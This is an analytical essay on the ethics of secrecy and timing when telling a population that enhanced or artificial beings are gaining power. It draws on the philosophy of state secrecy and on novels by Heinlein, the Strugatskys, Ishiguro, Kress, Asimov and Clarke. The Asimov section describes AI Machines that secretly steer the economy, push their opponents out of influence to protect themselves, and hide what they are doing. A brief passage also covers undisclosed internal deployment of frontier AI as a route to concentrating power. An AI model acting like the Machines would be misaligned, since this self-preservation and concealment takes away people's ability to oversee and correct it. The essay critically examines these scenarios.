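# Telling a Population About Enhanced or Artificial Humans: Secrecy, Timing and Trust When Control Is Changing Hands

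## What is the disclosure problem?

The disclosure problem is whether to tell a population about something that changes who holds power over them and, if so, who should tell them, when and how. It arises in transitional societies, where control is passing from one group or kind of decision-maker to another. Novelists and screenwriters have built plots on it, lawyers and political philosophers know parts of it as the problem of state secrecy, and writers on AI policy encounter a version of it when companies build models and do not release them.

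### The council's secret

Suppose a council of twelve governs a country of nine million people. The council knows that about three hundred inhabitants are enhanced humans, meaning that breeding, gene editing or some other technology has raised their abilities or lifespan above the ordinary range. They look like everyone else, and nobody outside the council has noticed them. They do well in examinations and elections, and the council projects that within eight years they will hold most of the ministries, senior judgeships and military commands. No law forbids this. The next general election is in three years, and the council is meeting to decide what, if anything, to say. The case is much the same if the three hundred are artificial humans, created beings that are persons or pass for them: clones, androids, or programs that people take for human.

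The council could hide four facts: that enhanced people exist, what they can do, who they are, and who is really in control. Those in control may or may not be the people who hold office.

Each of these facts can become public without the others. The council could announce that enhanced people exist without naming them. It could admit that they rarely fall ill but leave out that they can plan better than any ordinary civil servant. Voters can know who the finance minister is without knowing that she is enhanced. Even if the population learned that the three hundred exist, what they can do and who they are, it might still not know whether they act together or have never met.

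But the four are hard to keep apart. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) describes what American intelligence lawyers call the mosaic theory, in which outsiders collect pieces of information that look harmless individually and combine them to work out what is being hidden. If the council says that enhanced people exist and that they sleep three hours a night, neighbours can start listing people who might be enhanced. So a council that wants to protect individuals has a reason to say little about abilities, even though that is the information voters would most need to judge how much power is shifting.

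Pozen builds on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's work on secrets in private law, which used two roles, a keeper and a target. Pozen objects that these two roles are not enough when the keeper is a government, because many groups inside it may know the same secret and many groups outside may have reason to care about it, each in its own way. In the council's case, at least four parties have a stake in the decision.

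The people keeping the secret want to choose when to reveal it, though their reasons may differ. One councillor may fear a massacre of the enhanced, while another may fear losing her seat. The population wants to know while it can still do something about it. The enhanced want safety and fair treatment, but some may not know that they are enhanced, such as a judge whose grandparents joined a breeding programme and never mentioned it. Rivals, such as a neighbouring state or an ambitious faction at home, may already have found out.

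The usual defence of secrecy fails when rivals already know the secret. Governments mostly justify secrets by the need to keep information from people who would do harm with it, and Pozen remarks that such people often have a weaker claim to the information than the average citizen. If the neighbouring state already has the list of three hundred names, the council's silence keeps the facts only from the citizens, who had the better claim to them. The neighbour can also put pressure on the council by threatening to publish the list.

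### Secrecy, privacy and lying

The disclosure problem is partly a matter of privacy, since the facts concern the bodies of three hundred people, but it is also a matter of secrecy. Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, argues that philosophers have too readily assumed that an account of privacy will also serve as an account of secrecy. In both, somebody controls certain other people's access to a set of facts. But privacy covers personal matters and is mostly passive. I can keep my voting record private just by not talking about it, and if you ask, I am entitled to tell you to drop the subject. Secrecy can cover anything, and it takes work because the keeper has to conceal the facts. Dentith doubts that people are as entitled to their secrets as they are to their privacy.

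On this account, some of the council's four facts are personal and others are not. That a particular woman is enhanced is personal to her, so she has a claim to decide who is told. Who commands the army is not personal information. The existence of the enhanced as a group is harder to classify, but a council can usually disclose it without exposing any individual, unless people can identify someone by combining it with other information (the mosaic problem).

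A private fact can also become a secret. Dentith's example is gender identity, which a person may simply not discuss but may have to hide from the authorities under an oppressive regime. An enhanced person who expects a mob would be in the same position. The judge who does not know what she is has neither privacy nor a secret, because the council is hiding the fact from her too and she has no control over who knows it.

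Lying goes further than keeping a secret. According to Lee's course notes, *Bok*, the philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information or evidence from reaching them. She presumes that every lie is wrong until someone justifies it, but she makes no such presumption about secrets, some of which need no defence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* concludes that nobody can lie merely by leaving something out, because lying requires making a statement. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, distinguishes both lying and deception from withholding information. Deception is, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. A council that says nothing about the enhanced is withholding information. If it pays for true but irrelevant newspaper articles about its ministers' healthy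 diet, hoping that readers will draw the wrong conclusion, it is deceiving people without lying. If its spokesman says that there are no enhanced people, he is lying.

In practice these are hard to keep separate for long. Silence works while nobody asks. Once a journalist asks whether any minister is enhanced, she will take "no comment" as a sign that there is something to find, and the spokesman will be tempted to say no. Intelligence agencies handle this by neither confirming nor denying that the information exists. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, calls a secret of this sort a black secret. But this response protects a secret best when officials give it routinely, and a council that had never needed it before would reveal a good deal by starting now.

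### Deep and shallow secrets

The journalist's question matters because learning that a secret exists changes what people can do about it. Scheppele gives the example of an employee whose boss held a closed meeting about her performance last week. If she knows about the meeting but not what was said, the secret is shallow, and she can decide whether to find out. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and vigilance won't help her because nothing prompts her to look.

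Pozen adapts the distinction to governments. He calls a state secret deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn of it, check it or influence what the officials do with it. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and can make some estimate of what it is. Most secrets lie between the two, and Pozen measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they learn it.

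The council's secret is very deep by all four measures. Twelve people know it, and they have the same duties and much the same interests. Pozen thinks the variety of people who know a secret matters as well as the number. In his running example, a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and they would probably object. By the same reasoning, telling one appeal judge and the leader of the opposition would make the council's secret shallower than telling twenty more of its own clerks would.

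How much outsiders know is the awkward measure, because it depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to be developing weapons in secret, but Pozen supposes that hardly anyone expected a nuclear one. The bomb was therefore a deep secret if described as a nuclear programme, but not if described simply as a weapons programme. His test is whether the facts already in public gave people any real notice of what was going on. The council might plead that everyone knows about gene editing and that clever people tend to rise, but those facts give no citizen notice that most of her future government belongs to a group she has never heard of.

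Pozen counts an assassination plot as a deep secret even if the public hears of it the day after the killing, because the disclosure comes too late for anyone to affect the decision.

He places the open secret below the shallow secret. Everybody knows an open secret, but no official will confirm it. People in Stalin's Soviet Union knew that certain acts could send them to a labour camp, though the authorities published no list of them. A country can gradually end up with a similar secret about its enhanced ministers, where everyone is sure which ministers are enhanced but no newspaper can print it.

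One announcement can leave the council's four facts at different depths of secrecy. Suppose the chairman says on television that enhanced people exist and that some hold public office, but that he will not name them. Their existence is no longer a secret. Their names are now a shallow secret, because people know the names are being withheld and can campaign for their release or hunt for them. If the three hundred also meet every month to settle policy among themselves, those meetings remain as deep a secret as before, and perhaps a safer one, because the public now believes it has heard the worst.

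Shallow secrets can still be harmful. The legal scholar Condon, writing after Pozen, draws attention to those that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct by governments. Citizens may know for years that officials are withholding something but be unable to find out what it is.

### Why a change of control is harder

Pozen and Sagar write about ordinary state secrets, such as covert operations, surveillance and intelligence budgets. Most of what they say also applies to the council, but two of their worries become much more serious when the secret is a transfer of power.

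The first is that the people who choose the date may gain from delaying it. Pozen lists a standard complaint against secrecy, that it lets insiders gather power at the expense of outsiders. That gain is a side effect of a covert operation, but in the council's case the delay itself shifts power, because each year of silence brings more enhanced people into office without anyone having had the chance to object. Some councillors may be enhanced, or may expect posts from those who are. Even an honest council faces a difficulty that Sagar regards as built into the institution. Nobody can weigh the harm of a disclosure in public without making the disclosure, so the officials whose conduct is in doubt have to weigh it themselves. He compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

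The second worry is that the population may lose the power to object before it learns there was anything to object to. Sagar names elections, public opinion and public deliberation as the ordinary ways citizens oversee a government, and shows that all of them depend on information. In the council's country, voters in the election three years from now will choose among candidates without knowing which of them are enhanced, or that it might matter, and newspapers will debate other issues, such as taxes.

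Democracies can fall back on judging secrets afterwards. Jeremy Bentham defended this approach because the harm of publicity passes with time but the good lasts. Sagar finds it weak even for ordinary secrets, because officials destroy papers and a later government may have its own reasons to keep the file shut. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, George W. Bush issued an order letting a sitting president withhold the papers of past ones. Historians expected Reagan's papers to contain information about the Iran-Contra affair and Bush's own father. Sagar also cites Tocqueville's point that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

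A change of control goes further than this, because it can remove the independent people who would judge the secrecy afterwards. If the council waits eight years, most of the judges, ministers and archivists will be enhanced. They might be scrupulous, but the population would have to take that on trust.

There is still a good case for waiting. Pozen imagines health officials who discover an unknown virus and do not yet know how it spreads. An early announcement might let people take precautions, but it might also start a panic and turn neighbours against the sick, and officials could not take it back. The council can make much the same argument about three hundred people whom a frightened crowd might kill. But it cannot assume that waiting is the cautious choice, because it has fewer options each year, whereas the health officials can reconsider next week and still have all of theirs.

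How much worse this makes the problem depends on whether the change can be undone. If enhanced ministers stand for re-election and leave when they lose, a late disclosure does familiar damage, some of which voters can repair. If they live for two centuries and appoint one another for life, disclosure may stop making any difference well before anyone feels ready for it. A council that quietly plans to speak only once nobody can stop the change also fails Kant's publicity test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, under this test a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity.

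### Terms for the case of AI

The same problem can arise with machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive work. OpenAI's definition requires only that systems be "generally smarter than humans". A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before public release and sometimes without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it.

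They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and a growing number never to be released. An internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, and the company can use it for AI research, which would widen its lead. One of the two dangers they concentrate on is that a company could build up power this way, undetected, until it disrupted democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They present this as a scenario and acknowledge how little outsiders know about existing internal use. In Pozen's terms, the general practice is a shallow secret, since anyone who follows the industry knows that companies use their own models. A particular model with abilities that nobody outside the company has reason to suspect would be a deep secret.

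## What happens in fiction when enhanced or artificial people are hidden among others?

A novel or screenplay has room for detail that a short invented case like the council's leaves out. It can show a secret-keeper who believes in his reasons, a hidden person who wants something, and small decisions that add up. The reader can follow a motive to its consequences and judge at each step whether anyone would really act that way.

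Writers choose what happens in their stories, so fiction can't test a scenario the way an experiment can. This limits an idea that Tereshchenko (2024), in *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)*, credits to earlier critics such as Elana Gomel. They treated science fiction as a laboratory for scenarios of how Soviet society might develop.

Fiction also favours some outcomes over others. Plots need trouble, and the reader has to learn the secret, so hidden people in fiction are nearly always found out and usually suffer for it. A breeding programme that stayed hidden for good, or an announcement that everybody took calmly, would give a novelist little plot. The council therefore cannot use novels to estimate how likely a massacre is, however many it reads. But councillors can find in a single novel a way their plan might fail that they had not considered, and judge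 for themselves how plausible it is.

### The Howard Families' experiment

Robert A. Heinlein published *Methuselah's Children* as a magazine serial in 1941 and expanded it into a book in 1958. Its hidden people live longer than their neighbours but have done nothing wrong. Ira Howard, who grew rich as a supplier in the American Civil War, died of old age before he was fifty and left his money to prolong human life. His trustees paid people with long-lived grandparents to marry one another and have children. By the twenty-second century these couples' descendants, the Howard Families, can expect to live past 150. They hide this from everyone else by faking their deaths and taking new identities, a practice they call the Masquerade.

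The Families hide for safety, and the Masquerade gets them through the dictatorship of Nehemiah Scudder. After his defeat a free society takes over, and some members reveal themselves as an experiment, hoping that it will be friendly. This seems to be a careful staged disclosure, which gives out information in planned steps, because only some of the Families come forward and they wait for a government that respects people's rights.

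The public believes that the Families are old but rejects their explanation, selective breeding. Breeding can't help anyone already born, but a treatment could, and people conclude that the Families have one and are keeping it for themselves. Slayton Ford, the Administrator who governs Earth, believes the Families' explanation but cannot stop the efforts to force the supposed treatment out of them. The Families eventually hijack a starship and leave the solar system, taking the deposed Ford with them.

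The public's suspicion is mistaken but understandable. The Families cannot prove that they have no further secret, and they kept this one for generations. In Pozen's terms, they disclosed a deep secret and the public took it for a shallow one. The council could meet the same disbelief. If the chairman announces that a breeding programme ninety years ago produced the three hundred, some listeners will believe that an injection did it and want it for themselves.

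The Families also could not call off the experiment if it went badly, as is normally possible with a trial, because nobody could make the public forget that such people existed.

When the Families return seventy-four years later, nobody has reason to envy them, because scientists trying to reproduce a secret the Families never had have found a way to extend human life indefinitely. The scientists went looking because the Families had come forward, so a longer silence would probably have delayed the treatment. That weakens the case a councillor might make for revealing an advantage only when everyone can share it. But Heinlein chose to have the research succeed, and a real disclosure might not lead to a treatment.

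Not everyone reads the book as a story about secrecy. Alexei Panshin, in *Heinlein in Dimension* (1968), thought its main theme was escaping death. The novel won a prize for classic libertarian science fiction in 1997, and a libertarian reader may well think the public would have tried to rob the Families whatever anyone had told them.

### The man who was not told what he was

The Howard Families knew what they were, but in Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Жук в муравейнике* (*Beetle in the Anthill*), a Soviet novel of 1979–80, the keepers hide the secret above all from the person it concerns. The novel is set on a future Earth that is close to a communist utopia and sends agents called Progressors to speed up the history of less developed planets. Explorers once found an alien machine in space with human embryos in it. The embryos grew into about a dozen children, who are now adults and do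 not know where they came from. One of them, Lev Abalkin, is a Progressor.

Rudolf Sikorski, who runs Earth's counter-intelligence service, KOMKON-2, keeps the secret along with a few others. He suspects that the machine belonged to the Wanderers, a civilisation far more advanced than Earth's, and that each child may carry a hostile programme. The carrier would be human in every detectable way and know nothing about the programme, even when it started. Sikorski accepts that this is wildly improbable but thinks nobody has the right to take comfort from that.

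The Strugatskys show how much work such a secret takes. At the start, Abalkin has returned to Earth and failed to register, and Sikorski gives a subordinate, Maxim Kammerer, five days to find him. Kammerer must work alone and use a cover story with everyone he questions. He has never met such secrecy on Earth. He receives a paper file of 273 numbered sheets, which he must not copy. A note in the file reports that two of "our twins" have met by accident on another planet, and that somebody has already taken measures. Keeping the secret evidently now includes keeping the foundlings apart. Tereshchenko adds that the authorities sent them to work off Earth to limit any harm they might do.

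The secret also leaves traces in the records. The first sheet of Abalkin's secret file lists his schools, postings and doctors but no parents, while the public database names two. According to TV Tropes' *Beetle in the Anthill*, a guide written by fans, his parents never existed, so the public entry is false. Anyone who sees both records can tell that something is wrong. Kammerer notices the discrepancy but decides that it is probably none of his business.

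Abalkin has come home to find out who he is. He avoids the authorities and looks for answers, which he might do either because he has found out that people have lied to him all his life or because his programme has just started. Sikorski cannot tell which, partly because of his own secrecy. If Abalkin had always known about the embryos, his disappearance would have been much better evidence that something had changed in him. Sikorski kills him as a precaution, and the reader never learns whether there was a programme.

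Critics mostly condemn Sikorski. Tereshchenko thinks he comes to resemble a KGB officer and cites the philosopher Boris Mezhuev, who compared Sikorski with Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. Kozlov (2024), in *Преобразование идеологических парадигм в творчестве братьев Стругацких*, a dissertation on the brothers' changing ideology, calls Sikorski's killing of Abalkin the only murder in their utopia. He likens it to states killing people for their nationality or class, because Abalkin dies for his origin. But he also says Sikorski's fears had some basis, because the sequel shows an outside influence at work on Earth.

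Characters in the novel also disagree about secrecy. Isaac Bromberg, a scientist who has quarrelled with Sikorski for years, wants all information to circulate freely. Kammerer thinks Abalkin would have been happier if he had never learned the truth. The Tagorans, an allied insect-like species, had kept the embryos in a similar machine from maturing. When they learned that humans had let theirs mature, they withdrew all their people from human planets and broke off contact for twenty-five years.

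Sikorski's arrangement has no end date, which is its worst feature in terms of timing. He has kept watch on the foundlings since they were children but has no plan for telling them anything. When one of them starts to find out for himself, Kammerer has five days to deal with it.

### A new kind of human

The brothers returned to the subject in *The Time Wanderers*, which appeared in a magazine in 1985 and 1986. A few people, at most one in a hundred thousand, can become "ludens", beings whose physiology and consciousness are different but who can still pass for human. The ludens stay hidden, and people who could become ludens do not know it. Their reason for hiding is obscure, and Tereshchenko finds their motives incomprehensible. The brothers may have intended this, since the rest of humanity can no longer follow what the ludens are doing.

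Toivo Glumov, probably Abalkin's son, works under Kammerer and searches for signs that the Wanderers are interfering on Earth. When his wife objects that a superior intelligence must be good, he replies that he worries about the Wanderers doing good as they understand it. Glumov turns out to be able to become a luden himself. He tells Kammerer that he is a human being and does not want the people he loves to seem like children to him, but he later changes and leaves.

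Bromberg had predicted in a memorandum that humanity would divide into two unequal parts by a criterion nobody knew, and that the smaller part would permanently overtake the larger. The public learns this in what the characters call the Great Revelation, when nothing can be done about it. People who lack the capacity cannot join the ludens or catch up with them. Kozlov describes the news as the end of history for everyone else, who must live with the knowledge that they are a dead-end branch of evolution. When Gorbovsky, one of Earth's elder figures, tells a luden that ludens are still people, and Earthlings too, Kozlov compares him to a drowning man clutching at a straw.

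This might be what happens if the council waits the full eight years. An election or a debate would no longer change who was ahead, even though nobody had taken the ministries by force.

The two scholars disagree about where the ludens come from. Kozlov thinks the alien Wanderers select them, which would mean that Sikorski identified the danger correctly but killed a man who may have had no part in it. Tereshchenko reads the hidden organisation as a human one, and the supposedly alien element as something internal to Earth's own society. In that case, the security service spent decades watching for outsiders while the change happened among its own staff, and its precautions would have been useless even if Sikorski had been much gentler.

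On either reading, the novel is good evidence of how progress looked to two disillusioned Soviet writers, but weaker evidence of how a population would react to the news. In their working diary for January 1983, the brothers noted the idea that the Wanderers would wait for humanity to reach communism and then start altering its biology. Kozlov concludes from the diary that they worked out the plot afterwards, so they began with the division of humanity and then found events that would lead to it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris* places both novels in an "even more sombre" phase of their work, and Kozlov connects the darkening of their utopia with their generation's disappointment in the Soviet project.

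### Machines that look human

Sikorski feared that a person was carrying a hostile programme without knowing it. The television series *Battlestar Galactica* uses the same premise, but there the danger is real. In the opening 2003 miniseries, the Cylons, robots that humans built, break a forty-year armistice and destroy almost all of humanity in a nuclear attack. The survivors escape in a fleet protected by the warship Galactica. Its commander, William Adama, then discovers that some Cylons now look, sound and act human. He learns from an anonymous note that there are twelve models, and later that each exists in many copies.

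Adama and the new president, Laura Roslin, don't tell the fleet that Cylons can pass as human, because they expect panic. But they have already acted on that knowledge. After the scientist Gaius Baltar accused a public relations man named Aaron Doral, without evidence, of being a Cylon, they left Doral behind on a space station while he protested that he was human. Doral was a Cylon, but the leaders had no good way of knowing that.

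The leaders stay silent for a few weeks. In the episode "Litmus" (2004), another copy of Doral comes aboard Galactica with a group of civilians. Adama and his second-in-command recognise the face only when Doral is already deep inside the ship. Doral then blows himself up, killing three people and injuring thirteen. Afterwards, Roslin tells the public that Cylons can look human and gives reporters photographs of the two models the leaders know about.

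If she had released the photographs a week earlier, a guard might have stopped Doral at the door. The leaders had weighed the danger of panic, but their silence left ordinary people unable to protect themselves or anyone else. Two episodes later, people in the fleet use the pictures to identify and detain a copy of the other known model.

Disclosure after an attack has its own drawbacks. People learn when they are most frightened that any neighbour may be a machine, and they can check for only two faces out of twelve. There is no working test yet. Baltar is building one, but when it later shows that the pilot Sharon Valerii, known as Boomer, is a Cylon, he is too afraid to report the result and tells her that she is human. Boomer, who had not known what she was, shoots Adama at the end of the first season.

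The search for infiltrators goes wrong quickly, mainly because of the official investigation rather than the crowd that Roslin feared. Adama asks Sergeant Hadrian, who is in charge of discipline on the ship, to investigate the bombing, and she asks for an independent tribunal that her superiors cannot overrule. Roslin warns that it could turn into a witch hunt. Hadrian treats a mechanic's refusal to incriminate himself as a sign of guilt and eventually implies that Adama is protecting collaborators. Adama dissolves the tribunal and has her arrested. A young crewman goes to prison because he falsely confessed to protect his chief.

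Ronald D. Moore, the executive producer, wrote on his blog that he wanted viewers to argue about whether Adama had protected justice or merely shut down a legally constituted court. Some reviewers thought the script made Adama's decision too easy. Hadrian is close to the truth when she suspects the mechanic and his lover, Boomer, but Susan Tankersley, who gave the episode an F, complained that the tribunal's clumsiness obscures this point. Other critics have read Roslin's presidency as a comment on George W. Bush's. That limits what the council could learn from the story, because the writers shaped the frightened fleet with Americans' behavior after the attacks of September 2001 in mind.

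### Told and not told

All these leaders treat disclosure as something that either has or has not happened. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* (2005), people have been told the truth but still do not know it in any useful sense. The narrator, Kathy H., grew up at Hailsham, a boarding school in an alternative England where clones are raised for their organs. The clones start to "donate" as young adults and usually die by the fourth operation.

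The teachers, called guardians, do not exactly hide this. Kathy feels she vaguely knew about donations from the age of six or seven. When the guardians give their first proper lectures on sex, they mix in remarks about donations, and the children, who are much more interested in sex, pay little attention to the rest. Kathy's friend Tommy suspects the guardians planned all of it, telling the children each new thing when they were slightly too young to understand it, so that they would absorb it without examining it. Kathy doubts the guardians were that cunning, but she thinks he may be partly right.

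One guardian, Miss Lucy, cannot bear it. When she overhears some of the older pupils talking about becoming film stars, she tells them plainly that they will never do anything like that, because others have already decided what their lives are for. She says the trouble is that they have been "told and not told". The pupils are more puzzled by her behaviour than by the news, and some of them reply that they already knew. Miss Lucy leaves the school.

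Years later Kathy and Tommy find the former head, Miss Emily, who defends the policy. She says the guardians sheltered the children, which sometimes meant keeping things from them. If the children had really understood their future, she argues, they would not have bothered with lessons or painting, and would have had no childhood. This is a more serious reason than Sikorski's, as it appeals to the interests of the people kept in ignorance. But the policy also suits everyone who wants the organs, because nobody ever has to restrain the clones. Kathy and Tommy's one hope is a false rumour that couples in love can postpone their donations.

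The ordinary public in the novel has the opposite problem. The programme is close to an open secret among them, but they learned of it only when they no longer wanted to know. Miss Emily explains that medical advances came so fast after the war that people had cures before they asked where the organs came from. By the time they began to think about the clones, nobody was willing to give up a cure for cancer, so they persuaded themselves that the clones were not quite human.

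Hailsham was part of a campaign to change their minds, but the campaign lost its supporters after a scandal about enhancement, and the school closed. A scientist named Morningdale had been offering parents children of superior intelligence or athletic ability. People could tolerate clones who existed to supply them with organs, but they feared created children who might take their own children's places. The episode may be relevant to a council with three hundred enhanced citizens, though Ishiguro gives it only a page or two.

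Many readers ask why the clones never run away. Ishiguro has said in interviews that he was interested in how people accept that they will die, and the novelist M. John Harrison, reviewing the book in the *Guardian*, argued that it is not really about cloning at all. If they are right, the clones stay because they represent people accepting death. Their passivity does not show that a population told early and vaguely will be docile. The guardians' method is more believable, because it needs no technology. Officials who mention a troubling fact early, in vague terms, and alongside something more interesting can later say truthfully that they never concealed it.

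### Hostility without a secret

Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* (a 1991 novella, expanded into a novel in 1993) is a useful contrast to these stories, which might suggest that concealment is what turns people against the enhanced and that an honest start would avoid this. Roger Camden, a rich financier, pays geneticists for a daughter who will never need to sleep. Leisha has eight more waking hours a day than other children, and she and the other "Sleepless" are also unusually intelligent and cheerful. Their existence becomes public while they are still young, and Leisha and her friends live openly under their own names, unlike the first gene-edited children in the real world, whose identities have stayed private.

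The Sleepless still meet hostility, though ordinary people, the "Sleepers", do not accuse them of deceit. The Sleepers complain that nobody can compete with a classmate or colleague who works through the night, and some want rules to keep the Sleepless out. The hostility grows when doctors find that the Sleepless do not seem to age, a fact that had been unknown rather than hidden. Of the council's four facts, what enhanced people can do may be the hardest to disclose properly, since the keepers may not yet know all of it.

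Kress has described the book as a response to Ayn Rand and Ursula K. Le Guin on what the able owe to everyone else. The title comes from an argument about whether someone who gives a dollar to one beggar in Spain must also give to the next hundred. To explore that question, Kress needed the public to resent the Sleepless, so the book cannot show that openness fails. It does give a believable account of resentment that starts without a secret.

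Openness still lets the Sleepless find one another as teenagers and argue over how to respond. Leisha trains as a lawyer and puts her faith in the law, while her friend Tony Indivino wants them to withdraw to a guarded settlement called Sanctuary. Leisha's twin sister Alice, who sleeps like anyone else and has resented her for years, eventually helps her rescue a Sleepless child from abusive parents. Abalkin's keepers made sure that he never knowingly met another foundling, and he had nobody to argue with about how to respond or to ask for help.

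## What happens in fiction when the secret is who rules?

The hidden people in Heinlein's and Kress's novels govern nobody, and their neighbours know who does. In other fiction, the secret is who is really in control, the last of the council's four facts. The people who keep such a secret usually claim that it protects those they rule. They may be right, but they would often lose their position if it came out, so a reader has reason to ask who gains from the secrecy.

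### A mayor who may be a robot

Two stories in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) concern a politician named Stephen Byerley. In "Evidence" (first published in 1946), he is a lawyer running for mayor. A rival, Francis Quinn, accuses him of being a robot because nobody has seen him eat, drink or sleep. The law forbids the use of robots on inhabited worlds, and most voters would not knowingly elect one.

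Quinn cannot prove that Byerley is a robot. Every robot in Asimov's stories has to follow the Three Laws: it may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, it must obey human orders that don't conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself when this doesn't conflict with the other two. Susan Calvin, the psychologist at the company that makes all the robots, explains that if Byerley breaks a law he is human, but if he keeps them all he may be a robot or just a very good man. She watches him eat an apple but doesn't take this as proof that he is human, because anyone able to build such a perfect copy would have included a stomach.

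Byerley refuses an X-ray on grounds of privacy. When Quinn's man objects that a robot has no right to privacy, Byerley agrees, but points out that the search warrant mentions a house belonging to him and that a robot cannot own property. Others may look inside his body only if he is a robot, but they cannot find out whether he is one without looking. An android among the council's three hundred could make the same argument.

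Byerley wins the election with a trick. His staff spread the word that he has never hit anyone and that a robot couldn't. When a heckler in a hostile crowd dares him to throw a punch, he knocks the man down. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, but after the election she tells him privately that a robot may hit a man if the man is another robot. Quinn's theory was that the real Byerley had been crippled in an accident and had built the candidate to replace himself. The recluse Quinn suspected had spent the months before the speech out of sight in the country. Years later Calvin says she thinks Byerley was a robot, but nobody can check because he had his body atomised when he died.

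Calvin believes that a robot would make the best possible official because it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption. She thinks it would also leave office after a decent term without revealing what it was, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. On her view the concealment is for the voters' good, and they do get a good mayor. But if she is right about Byerley, the voters had a rule against robots and were ready to apply it until he changed their minds with false evidence. The secret was shallow in Pozen's terms, since the voters knew what to ask, but this did not help them because they relied on one expert, Calvin, who had told them he was human.

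### Susan Calvin's guess

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when Byerley is World Co-ordinator. Four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of Earth, plan the economy. The public knows this and is mostly content, since war and famine have ended. People do not know whether the Machines do anything beyond answering economic questions.

Byerley has noticed some small errors. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is short of its target, and a food plant in Tientsin is laying people off. When he asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

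Vincent Silver, the director of research at the robot company, says that the Machines cannot malfunction. Nobody can feed them false data either, because they reject any figure that does not fit the rest, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. Byerley concludes that somebody must be ignoring their instructions. He finds that people connected with several of the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who oppose the Machines, and he plans to outlaw it.

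Calvin accepts everything except the claim that disobedience explains the errors. She argues that when an executive ignores a Machine, it takes his disobedience into account and can bias its next answer so that he does the right thing by disobeying. She concludes that the errors must be deliberate.

Susan Calvin traces the Machines' motive to the First Law. Because the Machines work for everyone, she reasons, the law must forbid them to harm humanity as a whole. Economic upheaval would harm humanity most, and the most likely cause of that would be the destruction of the Machines. They therefore have to protect themselves, and they do so by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. Rama Vrasayana, a Society member who ran an iodine plant, lost it to a competitor and now has a lesser job with the new firm. The First Law also explains the secrecy, because learning that the Machines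 were directing their future would hurt people's pride, and the Machines may not make people unhappy. She takes the Machine's reply as a refusal to tell.

Some of the evidence does favour her explanation over Byerley's, which is that the two men ignored good advice from the Machine. Villafranca, the canal's engineer, insisted that he had followed the Machine and that its answer had been different the first time. The Machine also failed to warn Vrasayana that he needed to modernise.

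But Calvin and Byerley have only Silver's word that the Machines make no mistakes. He admits that no human can check, because each Machine came from ten steps in which one computer helped design the next. The regional officials whom Byerley interviewed offer more ordinary explanations. In the East, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of production to nearly a tenth, while the yeast industry has grown twentyfold and become far more complicated. In Mexico, workers were once in short supply because too few women lived nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about sex. Cotton buyers judge a bale by touch and cannot explain how they do it. A Machine with perfect circuits could still go wrong for lack of such facts.

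Calvin's argument has other gaps. A Machine can allow for a man's disobedience only after it has learned his habits, so it could not allow for a first act of defiance. Byerley looked for Society members among people whose projects had failed but did not count the members who were doing well. "Admits of no explanation" normally means there is none. Silver had already suggested a more modest reading, that a Machine might be unable to answer when the data implied it could harm a human being. Calvin calls her conclusion a guess, based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

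Her guess would also be very hard to refute, since she can treat any failure that hurts an opponent as deliberate policy and any silence as kindness. A computer that cared only about its own survival might behave the same way. Asimov's readers can rule this out because they know the First Law binds the Machines, but a real population would have no such assurance about its rulers.

When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because climate, economics and war had always determined that future. Her answer is too quick, because the Machines, if she is right about them, have a plan that people could question, and a drought does not. She allows that the plan might lead to a farming society, a caste system or anarchy, preferably without anyone being told.

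The secret also nearly causes harm itself. Byerley is about to ban a legal organisation, and bar its members from responsible jobs, for sabotage that, by Calvin's account, they did not commit. Calvin tells the whole story to Byerley and later to the narrator, so if the knowledge is harmful, she has harmed at least two people.

### Fifty years behind glass

The people in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) know from the start that aliens are in charge. Ships appear over the major cities, and the aliens, called Overlords, impose peace. Their Supervisor, Karellen, lets nobody see him. He deals only with Rikki Stormgren, the secretary-general of the United Nations, from behind one-way glass. An opposition group called the Freedom League asks the Overlords to show themselves, and Karellen replies that they will in fifty years.

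According to EBSCO's guide to the novel, the Overlords say they stay hidden because they are too frightening to be seen and humans need time to get used to them. This is staged disclosure, and its two merits are that people know Karellen is withholding something and know when they will find out what it is. He also keeps his promise. On the appointed day he walks out of his ship with a child on each arm. He looks like the devil, with horns, leathery wings and a barbed tail, and the world accepts him. He was probably right that it would not have done so fifty years earlier.

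The delay suited the Overlords too. LitCharts' *Childhood's End* points out that the generation that remembered freedom has died by the time they emerge. The day before they emerge, people discover that only Karellen's ship was real and the ones over the other cities were illusions, so for decades anyone who considered resistance had been counting ships that did not exist. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) attributes the lack of effective opposition to the Overlords' overwhelming powers and apparent altruism, so the truth might have made no difference, but nobody on Earth could judge how great those powers were.

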